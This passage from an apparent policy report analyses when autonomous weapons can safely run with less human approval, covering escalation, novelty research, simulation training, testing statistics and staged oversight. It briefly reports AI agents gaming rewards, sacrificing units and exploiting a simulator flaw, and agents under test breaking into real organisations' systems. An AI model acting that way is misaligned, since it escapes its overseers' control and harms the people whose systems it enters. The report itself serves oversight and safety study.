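The approval rule affects how much practice people get. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 engagements and a supervisor watches 60 an hour, she will see an error about every 17 hours and may not recognise it. A reviewer who receives only uncertain cases makes hard judgements all day and keeps that skill, though she may lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

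Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that some tasks should be left to the machine. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot, who is still responsible, to keep her hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn also argues that having a person supervise a machine can add to the strain on people already under stress.

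However, the catapult launch is close to an ideal case for automation. It happens the same way thousands of times, engineers know exactly what a good launch is, and nobody is trying to deceive the computer. Choosing targets has none of these advantages. The example supports removing people from tasks that machines demonstrably do better, and Kahn herself emphasizes testing and training, which would show which tasks those are.

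### Whether the slower side loses

Saving personnel is rarely enough to persuade people to give up human approval. The stronger argument is that approval takes time, and a side that acts first can destroy the other's weapons before they fire. If the enemy stops waiting for approval, a side that keeps waiting will lose more often, so it must stop too. Hegseth made a related point when he announced the new command: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

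Even if both sides would rather keep people in control, each may drop human approval because it expects the other to. Neither can check whether the other has done so, since a strike looks much the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that approval is what slows a force down. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to find and identify a launcher, 30 seconds to review the strike and 10 minutes for an aircraft to arrive. Dropping the review would shorten the attack by about 1%. Hegseth's own complaint was that the acquisition system takes too long to buy and change weapons. The DASH trials support this point, because they saved time in drawing up plans, before anyone had to approve one. The Air Force divides the development of an executable plan into 13 steps, and DASH 3 tested only one of them.

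This reply will weaken as the other steps get faster. If software finds the launcher in a minute and a drone overhead can strike it in another minute, the 30-second review takes up a fifth of the total time. The reply is also weak in missile defence, where the speed of the incoming threat determines how much time is available. For most planned strikes, though, an army could save a lot of time elsewhere before it needed to change the review.

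Speed can also lose battles if it multiplies mistakes. Suppose one side carries out six plans a minute, 70% of them sound, and a slower rival carries out one and a half, 95% of them sound. The faster side carries out about three times as many sound plans but 24 times as many bad ones, so it does worse than its rival if a bad plan does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a good one does good. Shooting down its own aircraft or wasting its last missiles on decoys would easily do that much harm. Few forces could sustain six attacks a minute for long, and once missiles run short, the side that chooses targets better gains more from each one.

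Mistakes can also slow a force down later. The Patriot system was built to react quickly, but its friendly-fire incidents in 2003 led to a restriction that effectively took it out of the war.

These points can favour the software. If the DASH 3 results held up under fair conditions, the software would be both faster and more accurate, and waiting for a person would help only if that person caught the few remaining errors. The competitive argument would then be hard to rebut on military grounds, at least while the fighting stayed within the bounds both sides expect.

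### When two fast systems meet

Fast systems can also start or widen a war that neither side wants, even if each system follows its instructions correctly. For example, armed drones from two rival countries might be patrolling the same stretch of sea when one turns sharply to avoid bad weather. The second country's software classifies the turn as an attack and jams the drone's radio. The first country's software treats the jamming as a sign that missiles will follow, so it fires, and the second country's ships fire back. If each step takes five seconds, the exchange is over before a reviewer could finish one 30-second check.

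A similar accident happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An exchange then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could do that because every trader in that contract had to go through it, but no one has the same power over two armed forces.

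The evidence from military settings is thin because no two countries have used such systems against each other. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game shows that this can happen but not how likely it is. Kahn also lists inadvertent escalation among the risks of automation bias, so people who accept a machine's warning too readily could escalate even when a person must still approve the use of force.

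People have escalated crises without machines, and some fast systems make escalation less likely. A captain who trusts the ship's automatic guns to stop a missile has less reason to attack the launcher first. The danger of escalation comes mainly from systems that can strike back at whatever they identify as the attacker. A commander could let the guns fire at incoming missiles without approval but require approval for any shot at a foreign ship or aircraft.

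She could also imitate the exchange by capping the number of shots, which would give both governments time to call each other. But if only one side's weapons pause, that side is exposed to the other's next shot, and neither government can easily check how the other has programmed its weapons.

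## Preparing an AI for situations it was not trained on

A small team supervising many machines is most likely to be needed when something happens that the designers never considered. People who want to keep humans closely involved often argue as follows:

1. Combat produces situations that nobody foresaw.
2. An AI can fail in such situations without warning.
3. People supervise the AI partly to catch these failures.
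4. People should therefore step back only once the AI can handle such situations by itself.

Combat produces surprises. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian forces were better equipped than NATO expected, and their air defences forced NATO aircraft to fly high, where crews had trouble finding targets. Serbian forces also limited their use of radar, which made their missile launchers harder to locate. But some tasks leave much less room for surprise, such as firing only at supersonic objects that dive towards a ship.

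There is also good evidence that an AI can fail without warning. In 2021 Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force had described such a failure in a test of experimental target-recognition software. The software had been trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. An officer who relied on that confidence figure would have expected about 10% of the results to be wrong, when about 75% were. Simpson called the software "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

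This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an AI was trained in and those it is used in. Maven had a similar problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to an April 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on data from American operations in Afghanistan, and it was little use for following refugees in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of the country. This account comes second-hand from a podcast, but it suggests that people can catch such failures when they have time.

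People deciding in a hurry may not notice that an AI is facing a situation it was not trained on. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. It cites research, some of it on drivers, suggesting that people need about three seconds to grasp a situation at all and keep improving until about seven. Even five seconds is unlikely to be enough to work out that a vehicle is of a kind the software was not trained on.

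The conclusion of the argument therefore needs some changes. If a supervisor could not catch the failure anyway, keeping her in place does not make the weapon safe, and the commander should restrict the weapon or leave it at home. And nobody can show that an AI will handle every situation that nobody has imagined, so a literal reading would rule out stepping back for ever. A more practical condition is that the AI copes with surprises about as well alone as it does with a supervisor, or recognises an unfamiliar situation and does something safe. (How many tests it takes to establish this is a separate question.)

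### Kinds of surprise

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on unexpected situations. When announcing it, DARPA (2019) said AI was good at games with rigid rules but poor at adapting to an enemy's surprise actions, changing weather or unfamiliar terrain.

Researchers in the programme sorted surprises into eight categories. Objects are things without aims, such as buildings, and agents are things with aims, such as an enemy missile crew. Actions and goals cover what other agents do and why. Relations are fixed arrangements between things, and interactions are the ways things affect one another. The environment covers conditions that apply to everything, and events are changes that no agent caused.

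Chadwick and colleagues applied an earlier version of this list to a simulated air strike, in which an AI flies a fighter to destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers. Most of the examples in the table are theirs, but the weather and the empty store are new to this report.

| Surprise | SAIL-ON category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New terrain or weather | Objects, environment | Hills block the fighter's view; a sandstorm blinds its camera |
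| New objects or weapons | Objects, agents | An embassy stands near the store; the enemy's missiles fly further |
| Changed enemy behaviour | Actions, goals | The launchers start to move, or hunt the fighter instead of guarding the store |
| Deliberate deception | Actions | One launcher is a decoy |
| Broken sensors | Relations, interactions | A sensor sends nothing, or sends false data |
| A mission that no longer makes sense | None | The enemy has already emptied the store |

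The categories don't show how dangerous a surprise is. A sensor that goes silent is easy to notice, but one that sends plausible false data may mislead the software for the whole flight. Deception is even harder to notice, because the enemy chooses what the sensors pick up and will try to make it look ordinary.

The last row has no category because SAIL-ON tested whether an AI could still reach its goal after something changed. Chadwick and colleagues therefore kept the AI's goal fixed. But an AI that adapts well to longer-range missiles may still bomb an empty building or carry on after a ceasefire. Someone who knows why the commander ordered the strike has to notice when that reason no longer applies.

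### What SAIL-ON found

The programme ran until 2023. Ten teams built AI agents and six tested them. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that DARPA kept the two groups apart because a designer who knows what the surprise will be can prepare for it. The agents played games such as Monopoly and Angry Birds, recognised images and activities, and worked in a separate military simulation.

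In each trial, an agent began with familiar tasks. The testers then made a lasting change at a point the agent could not predict. They recorded whether the agent reported the change, whether it had raised a false alarm beforehand, and how well it performed afterwards. They compared it with a good conventional agent that had no means of adapting.

In the simulated air strike, the testers increased the range of the enemy's missiles. The AI did not detect the change. It kept sending aircraft on the same route, and the launchers kept shooting them down. A pilot who had just seen a colleague killed well outside the missiles' supposed range would probably have asked for a new plan.

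Chadwick and colleagues gave an agent one point for destroying the store, half a point for aborting, and nothing if it failed. Under these scores, the agent should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. A commander who valued the aircraft much more than the store could make aborting worth 0.9 points, so that the agent should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. By choosing the scores, the designer decides in advance how cautious the agent will be when something unexpected happens.

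*NovPhy* (2023), by Pinto, Gamage and colleagues, makes the most detailed comparison with people. It uses a version of Angry Birds, a game in which players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The researchers made one change for each SAIL-ON category and tested 47 people, none of them expert players, and 11 computer agents. The table gives the share of levels that players passed after they had time to adapt.

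| Category | Change | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pigs or blocks have a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| Actions | A rising air current gets stronger | 78% | 63% |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Environment | Gravity turns upside down | 92% | 3% |
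| Goals | The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 54% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% |

The agents had more practice than people, playing 40 changed levels to their four, but beat them only on the magnetic blocks. When the slingshot moved, the best agents did badly because their fixed aiming program could not handle the change. When gravity reversed, the best-scoring agent was one that fired at random.

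People correctly reported a change in 96% of trials, usually at the first changed level. Only four of the agents had to detect changes, and the best of them did so in about 45% of trials. These agents looked for a change in their pass rate, so they usually had to fail several times before they noticed one. In a weapon, those failures could be wrong engagements.

These agents are simple by 2026 standards, and current AI models learn unfamiliar games much better, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. The way the agents failed is still informative. Several otherwise capable agents dropped to zero because of one built-in assumption about the slingshot's position.

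Holder and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents coped without adapting, because their methods did not rely on what had changed. Describing the change correctly did not help much either. The programme also found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a surprise would be, which makes it hard for a commander to know whether next month's operation is within her system's abilities.

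### Varied simulation

The most direct way to prepare an AI is to show it more situations. Engineers build a simulator and change the terrain, weather, forces and sensor faults from one run to the next. The AI tries different actions, gets rewards for good results, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. The engineers then test it on combinations of these conditions that they kept out of training.

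Varied training in simulation works best for new terrain, bad weather and broken sensors, which people can list and a simulator can imitate. A simulated sandstorm costs almost nothing, so an AI can fly through thousands. But this training helps only with surprises that resemble something the engineers thought to vary. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues recommend varied training in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021), but say that nobody knows how much variety is enough.

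Later adjustments can also undo the benefit of varied training. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape, which engineers then tested and adjusted only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment could make it work better in Europe and worse in the tropics, and nobody would find out until someone used it in the tropics.

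Goecks and colleagues, who worked mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, trained AI commanders in two combat simulators. Across 100 battles in one simulator, the trained commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts. It also destroyed more of the enemy. But the researchers warn that such commanders will sacrifice their own units if that leads to a higher reward.

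The scoring explains why. In the other simulator, the AI gained 10 points for each enemy unit it destroyed and lost 10 for each unit of its own that was lost. Giving up one company to destroy two enemy companies therefore earned a net 10 points. A human commander might accept that exchange too, but she would have to justify it to her superiors and to the soldiers' families. The researchers could increase the penalty for losses, but too high a penalty would teach the AI to avoid fighting, and they found it hard to strike a balance.

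An early version also found a flaw in the simulator that let it drive armoured vehicles across impassable ground. Researchers often discover such tricks only when they watch the AI after training. A simulation may also fail to contain the AI. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into real organisations' systems.

### Training against an opponent that adapts

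To prepare an AI for changes in enemy behaviour, engineers can train a second AI that is rewarded only for beating it. The first then learns to resist the second's attacks, the second looks for new ones, and the cycle repeats. Engineers usually keep training the first AI against older opponents too, so that it does not forget how to beat them.

A good result against one opponent may not carry over to others. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) combined a learned "manager", which chose where groups of units should go, with fixed scripts that moved the units and fired. In a simple combat simulation, this hybrid scored 490 points on average. Scripts alone scored about −1, and an AI that learned to control every unit itself scored −603. But the hybrid faced the same scripted opponent in testing as in training, on the same sets of randomly generated scenarios. Even then,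 the averages for its five training runs ranged from 13 to 692. The experiment is good evidence for dividing the work between learning and scripts, but it did not test how the hybrid handles situations it was not trained on.

Training against an adaptive opponent can still leave weaknesses that others will find. Go programs became stronger than any professional largely by playing against themselves, but in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against one of them. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, a plan that a human player would have noticed. Another AI had discovered this weakness by playing the program repeatedly. Researchers later retrained Go programs to resist such attacks, but new attacks still beat them.

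The game of Go has fixed rules, but a real enemy can change almost anything. A simulated opponent may learn to move its launchers at night, but it cannot learn to park them beside a clinic if the simulator contains no clinics.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since training can't cover everything, engineers also try to make a system detect inputs that are unlike its training data. In one method, they record the internal measurements a neural network makes of each training image, and the software flags any new image whose measurements are far from all of these. Engineers set the cutoff distance by deciding what share of familiar images they are willing to flag by mistake, such as 1%.

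Another method is to have the AI predict what should happen next and raise an alarm when something else happens. If it predicts no missiles beyond 50 km, a missile hitting an aircraft at 60 km should trigger the alarm. This would be too late for that aircraft but could save the next. Engineers can also compare independent sensors and have the system raise an alarm when they disagree, such as when a camera shows clear sky but the radar shows a helicopter.

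Chadwick and colleagues point out that a missile that flies 51 km when the AI expects a maximum of 50 km is technically new but probably unimportant. If software warns about every such difference, its operators will learn to ignore the warnings, but if it warns only about large ones, it may miss a small change that matters, such as a white flag in the corner of an image.

A speaker at VPLOW, a workshop on computer vision in open-ended settings, said that detecting and describing novelty "turn out to be really hard". He added that familiar data provides no basis for generalising to very different data.

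Deception can defeat this approach. A good decoy looks like a launcher, so nothing about it is unfamiliar. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software classify it with high confidence as a speed-limit sign. An enemy who can tamper with the training data could train the software to classify civilian vehicles as military ones. The detector would then compare new images with the corrupted examples and flag nothing unusual.

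### Choosing when to abstain

A system that can estimate its own uncertainty can abstain from doubtful cases. The designer can reduce errors by requiring more confidence before the software acts, but the software will then leave more cases undecided.

| Confidence required | Vehicles the software classifies | Errors | Error rate | Vehicles passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0 |
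| 90% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 200 |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 500 |

As Chow's rule implies, the best setting depends on how much harm each handover does. If passing a vehicle to a person does a twentieth as much harm as an error, the 500 handovers at the strictest setting do as much harm as 25 errors. Adding the 5 real errors gives a total of 30, compared with 34 for the middle setting and 80 for no abstention, so the strictest setting is best. If each handover does a tenth as much harm as an error, the middle setting is best, with a total of 44. If it does three-tenths as much, it is best for the software to classify every vehicle itself.

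People also need time to review the cases they receive. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer needs an hour and 40 minutes for 200 vehicles and more than four hours for 500.

Suppose the army moves the software from a forest to a desert. It might still report at least 99% confidence for 500 vehicles but be wrong about 100 of them. The error rate would rise from 1% to 20%, but the software would pass the same number of vehicles to people, so nobody would see a warning. The Air Force's software failed this way in the test Simpson described, and no confidence setting up to 90% would have reliably caught the errors.

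Engineers can partly remedy this by checking a few hundred local images by hand before relying on the setting. If the software is right about only 80% of the vehicles for which it reports 99% confidence, they can correct the confidence figures or keep the software out of the desert. They would have to repeat the check when the season changes or the enemy paints its vehicles.

Surprises also tend to affect many machines at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo said afterwards that cars waiting in the road had added to the congestion. Sixty drones that meet the same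 new kind of decoy could also overwhelm their reviewers with requests.

### Adapting during use

An AI can also adapt to an unexpected change while it is operating. It has to notice the change, collect examples, adjust its behaviour, and check that the adjustment helped. The best agents in *NovPhy* did this and recovered much of their performance after several of the changes. Agents that could not adapt mostly continued to perform poorly.

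An agent learning to play Angry Birds gets a clear result within seconds, and losing a level harms nobody. War rarely offers either advantage. If nobody can confirm whether the lorry a drone hit carried soldiers or farm workers, the drone's software has no reliable feedback to learn from. An enemy could also mislead the software. For example, if the enemy repeatedly parks civilian cars around decoys, the software may learn to treat civilian cars as a sign of a target.

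An AI may lose old skills as it gains new ones, a problem that Holder and colleagues list among the main obstacles. Software that has adapted to the desert could fail when its unit returns to the forest. A weapon that changes itself also differs somewhat from the one that officials tested and approved.

It is safer for the weapon to record unfamiliar situations and for engineers to update it between missions, as Maven's developers did for Ukraine. The engineers can then test the new version before anyone uses it. Updating and testing take days or weeks, so in the meantime people have to handle those situations themselves, or the commander has to withdraw the system.

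### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can pair a complicated AI with a simple controller whose behaviour they have verified mathematically. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed this idea in the 1990s under the name Simplex. In a vehicle, the AI normally steers, while a monitor checks many times a second whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety from its current position and speed. The simple controller takes over just before that becomes impossible.

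The monitor can respond to a problem without identifying its cause. For example, it can pull a drone out of a dive towards the ground whether the cause is a storm, a software fault or an enemy trick. American F-16 fighters have a related system that overrides the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground. It has saved at least ten pilots since the Air Force introduced it in 2014.

This protects against unforeseen situations better than any amount of training, but only for rules that a simple program can check. A verified controller is therefore a good way to enforce limits that a commander sets in advance, such as "stay inside this area" or "disarm the warhead after 20 minutes." It cannot reliably enforce "do not attack people who are surrendering," because checking that rule requires the same uncertain image recognition that may already have failed. The controller also depends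 on its own sensors, so if an enemy falsifies the satellite signals used for positioning, the controller may keep the drone inside the wrong area.

### When stopping is dangerous

Training can't include situations nobody imagined, so it may matter more that a weapon recognises an unfamiliar situation than that it performs well in one. Recognition matters more for a weapon than it did for SAIL-ON's agents, which could do well without detecting a change accurately. Those agents were mostly playing games, where they could fail until they improved, whereas a weapon that destroys a bus has done the harm before it can learn anything.

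Recognizing an unfamiliar situation helps only if the AI then has a safe way to respond. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, two consultants writing for the think tank CEPA, say that AI vehicles respond to the unexpected by either freezing or carrying on as if nothing had happened, and that both are dangerous. The US Navy saw a case of each during a July 2025 test off California, when one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into it, according to Reuters.

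Holding fire is usually safe in a planned strike but not when a gun is defending a ship, so the commander needs to decide beforehand how the system should respond to unfamiliar situations in each task. She might set the gun to fire at any fast object diving at the ship, even one it doesn't recognize, and set an attack drone to turn back whenever its detector flags an unfamiliar situation.

The enemy can exploit both defaults. If a drone turns back from anything strange, the enemy can protect a launcher by covering it with odd shapes. If the gun fires at strange objects, the enemy can send cheap ones until it runs out of ammunition. For attack drones, a commander should usually accept this weakness, because letting a launcher escape does less harm than striking a school bus.

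### Whether people do better

In his article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro answers the argument from the unexpected by saying that novelty "cuts both ways", since a hurried person may do no better than the model. He adds that rules agreed in advance matter most in new situations, when individual intuition is most likely to fail.

Solly and Tarshish assume the opposite, writing in the CEPA article that trained, experienced people would adapt by drawing on what they and others have been through. But their main example is a human failure. In 2014 US Central Command expected Iraqi forces to hold off a few thousand Islamic State fighters near Mosul. Many of the Iraqi soldiers on the payroll were never at their posts, and the city fell. Despite their experience, the American officers did not realize that the troop figures were false.

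*NovPhy* partly supports the case for people. With very little practice, its participants noticed and handled changes they had never seen. But they took roughly 20 to 35 seconds per level, with no danger and no reported deadline. They were also playing a game about falling objects, which people have understood since infancy, and nobody has that much experience of reading radar tracks.

Real emergencies give mixed evidence. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov recognised a false alarm by using knowledge that was not in the satellite data. He had minutes to decide, a simple message and a good idea of what a real attack would look like. The crew of USS Vincennes, who were in a gun battle and already expected to be attacked, misread accurate data.

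No published experiment appears to have given trained military crews and current AI the same surprises with the same few seconds to respond. Armed forces could run one in existing simulators. One team would choose the surprises and keep them secret, as in SAIL-ON. Each surprise would go to a crew alone, the software alone, and both together. If adding a crew to the software didn't improve results with ten seconds to respond, but improved them greatly with two minutes, planners would know roughly how much time a supervisor needs to be useful.

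Until someone runs such a test, the best reason to expect more from a supervisor is that she may have information the model lacks, such as news that a ceasefire began an hour ago. But she needs time to use that information. When she has only a few seconds, keeping the weapon out of places where surprises are likely is probably safer than relying on her to spot one.

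## Deciding when tests justify less oversight

A commander who wants to stop approving each engagement needs evidence that the system rarely makes mistakes a person would have caught. She should know that these mistakes would do less harm than waiting for approval does before she replaces approval with a veto. Before she gives up the veto too, she should know that supervisors' vetoes prevent few mistakes or come too late, and that the weapon stays within the limits set in advance when nobody can communicate with it.

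### The rule of three

A weapon that makes no mistakes in testing may still make them in use. If it attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 trials on average, it has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without doing so. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record. If a system has no failures in n independent, representative trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

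The rule follows from the chance that a system completes every trial without a failure. If the system fails with probability p in each trial, that chance is (1 − p)^n for n trials, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. It falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n trials less than one time in 20.

To show that a weapon makes fewer than 1 wrong engagement in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no wrong engagements. If one occurs, they need about 4,740 trials in total, and if two occur, about 6,300.

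Testers should decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to accept. Suppose a weapon fails on average once in 1,000 trials, and its makers restart the count after every failure. Each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 trials without a failure, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will do so. Restarting is fair if engineers have repaired the fault, but the makers should report the abandoned attempts too.

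A strict test also rejects good weapons. A weapon that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures would pass it more often, but takes more time and money.

### How many trials a commander needs

The number of trials needed depends on how much harm the delay from human review causes. Under the rule for weighing error against delay, a commander can drop approval once the errors it prevents would do less harm than the threats that get through during the delay. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures for a planned strike and a ship under attack, and is based on the cautious assumption that a reviewer would catch every error.

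| Situation | Added chance that review lets a threat through | Clean trials needed if both errors are equally harmful | Clean trials needed if a wrong engagement is ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike | 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Ship under attack | 40% | 6 | 74 |

Six clean trials are enough to justify firing without review on the ship because waiting for a reviewer does so much harm there. They don't show that the gun is safe to switch on, since it could still be wrong in almost 40% of its engagements. A captain also has to consider whether firing without review is better than not firing at all.

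A trial counts as evidence about a mistake only if the weapon could have made that mistake. If testers fire 3,000 missiles at a ship and its gun engages all of them, they learn nothing about whether the gun would fire on an airliner. They need to include harmless objects, in roughly the proportions the ship will encounter.

Testers must also be clear about what they are counting. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be far too high for a system like Patriot, which may classify friendly aircraft millions of times in one war. To show that the rate was below 1 in a million, testers would need about three million trials without an error, which is possible only in simulation.

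### Why combat breaks the assumptions

The rule of three requires trials that are independent and representative, and military tests usually meet neither requirement. Suppose engineers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times with small variations. They have 3,000 results, but if the scenario largely determines the outcome, they have only about 30 independent trials. The rule then gives an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%. If the simulator models radar in rain incorrectly, all 3,000 results share the error.

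Simulated enemies are also easier to predict than real ones. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) reports that the computer-controlled aircraft that pilots train against are so predictable that instructors have to control much of their behaviour by hand. The survey also lists a separate problem, which is moving a trained AI from the simulator where it learned into a military simulation system. If an AI has trouble moving between two simulators, a good record in simulation is weak evidence of how it will perform in a real aircraft.

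A real enemy looks for the cases the weapon gets wrong. If he finds a decoy that fools it half the time and uses that decoy in a tenth of engagements, the error rate is at least 5%, however many trials the weapon passed without the decoy. Testers can hire a team to search for such tricks first, but they can't calculate a confidence level for tricks the team didn't think of.

Live trials avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive. Twenty live trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 15%.

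Testers can use fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a weapon makes all its errors when friendly aircraft return to base, and these aircraft are 1% of what it encounters. Thirty clean trials with returning aircraft would put the error rate for those aircraft below about 10%, and the overall rate below about 0.1%. Showing the same overall rate with ordinary trials would take 3,000 of them. But the smaller number is enough only if the engineers are right that the weapon makes no errors elsewhere.

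### What each kind of evidence can establish

Simulation is most useful for finding failures and comparing versions of the software, because engineers can repeat the same dangerous situation thousands of times. A failure in simulation is a much stronger reason to hold a weapon back than a clean record is to release it.

Live trials are most useful for checking the simulator. If the simulator predicts that a camera will recognise a lorry through haze at 2 km and the real camera does so only at 1 km, engineers know to distrust every simulated result that involved haze. Live trials can also reveal faults that nobody put in the simulator, such as a loose cable or radio interference. A few dozen flights or firings are enough to expose a common fault but will probably miss a rare one.

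Operational records include the real mix of traffic and the tricks the enemy uses. They also include near misses, which the people involved usually survive and can explain, as when a pilot radios that a battery has locked on to him. But armed forces often never learn whether a target was what the software took it for, and the records show the enemy's past tactics, which may have changed.

### Reducing oversight in stages

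A force can collect this evidence gradually by giving the system a little more freedom at each stage.

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence for advancing | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Runs beside people, who do not see its output | Error rate below the chosen limit in cases a second team has checked; accurate confidence figures | A software update restarts the count |
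| Approval | Proposes engagements for a person to approve | Few wrong proposals, according to reviewers who catch most planted errors | A software update or new theatre of war: silent running |
| Veto | Acts unless a supervisor stops it | Vetoes that prevent few errors or come too late; advance limits that hold with the link cut | A near miss or a rise in abstentions: approval |
| Limits only | Acts alone within advance limits | No further stage; audits continue | Any of these events, or a broken limit: approval, tighter limits or shutdown |

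Silent running harms nobody, because no one acts on the software's output. It also shows how people decide when they haven't seen the software's answer. A second team should investigate every case where the people and the software disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree, because both could be wrong for the same reason. That would have happened with the school in Minab if both had relied on the same outdated database. At 100 checked cases a day, testers would reach 3,000 in a month.

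During the approval stage, few refusals are good evidence of a low error rate only if the reviewers are alert. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors that examiners plant and find no real errors in 3,000 proposals. The rate of errors they would catch is then below about 1 in 1,000, so the total error rate is below about 1 in 900. If they caught only 10% of the planted errors, the same record would show only that the total rate was below about 1 in 100.

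Vetoes can also do harm. For example, supervisors might stop 40 of 2,000 engagements, and later checks might show that two of those targets were harmless and 38 were real threats. A commander should then keep the veto only if she thinks attacking a harmless target is more than 19 times as bad as failing to attack a real threat, or if she can train her supervisors to do better.

Restoring oversight should take much less evidence than reducing it. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of attacking a wrong target in its first 100 engagements, so a commander who sees this happen can't conclude that the tests were wrong. But another wrong engagement would usually do more harm than a few days of requiring approvals while engineers look for the cause. She should set the conditions for restoring oversight before she reduces it, because during an offensive it will be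 easy to find a reason to wait.

A rise in abstentions suggests that the system is meeting unfamiliar cases, but software can also make high-confidence errors on a new kind of terrain without abstaining more often. The weapon should therefore return to silent running whenever it moves to a new theatre, even if no warning has appeared. After a software update, engineers can save time by replaying recorded cases through the new version before they run it beside people.

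Restoring human approval also requires skilled reviewers, so a force that has dismissed its reviewers or let them lose practice can't readily go back to it. In missile defence, the window may be too short for approval even with skilled reviewers, so the commander would have to tighten the limits on the system, use another weapon or move the ship.

### DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme

DARPA followed part of this sequence in its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which taught AI to dogfight. In August 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in a simulated tournament. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave Heron's AI its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. The AI also favoured head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because the aircraft could collide.

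In December 2022 the programme moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. The first flights were against simulated opponents. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said these flights revealed some differences from the simulation but no major problems. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other.

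DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA didn't say who won them, and it doesn't seem to have published how often safety pilots took over on the other flights.

Even if none of the 21 flights had involved a takeover, the rule of three would still allow a takeover rate of up to about 14% per flight. Each flight included several manoeuvres, so there were more than 21 trials, but manoeuvres on the same flight are not independent. The software also changed by nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average, so no version built up a long record. The results are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter close to another aircraft and that engineers can update it quickly, but there are too few of them to show how often it would fail.

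ACE also tested flying, which is a different skill from choosing whom to attack. The AI knew which aircraft was its opponent, its weapons were simulated, and no airliners or civilians were nearby. A safety pilot takes over when the aircraft is about to crash or break a flight rule, so the absence of takeovers doesn't show whether the AI would attack the wrong target. The dogfights were one against one and at close range. Gorton and colleagues recommend more research on combat beyond visual range and on several aircraft working together.

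A later European trial moved to longer range. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter on three test flights, the last against a real aircraft. Centaur manoeuvred by itself but told the pilot on board when to fire, so firing was still at the approval stage. Three flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of more than 60%.

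### Who does the testing

The companies and offices that build a weapon want it to pass its tests, so someone else should decide whether it does. In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests, but since 1983 a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has approved their test plans for major weapons and reported the results to Congress.

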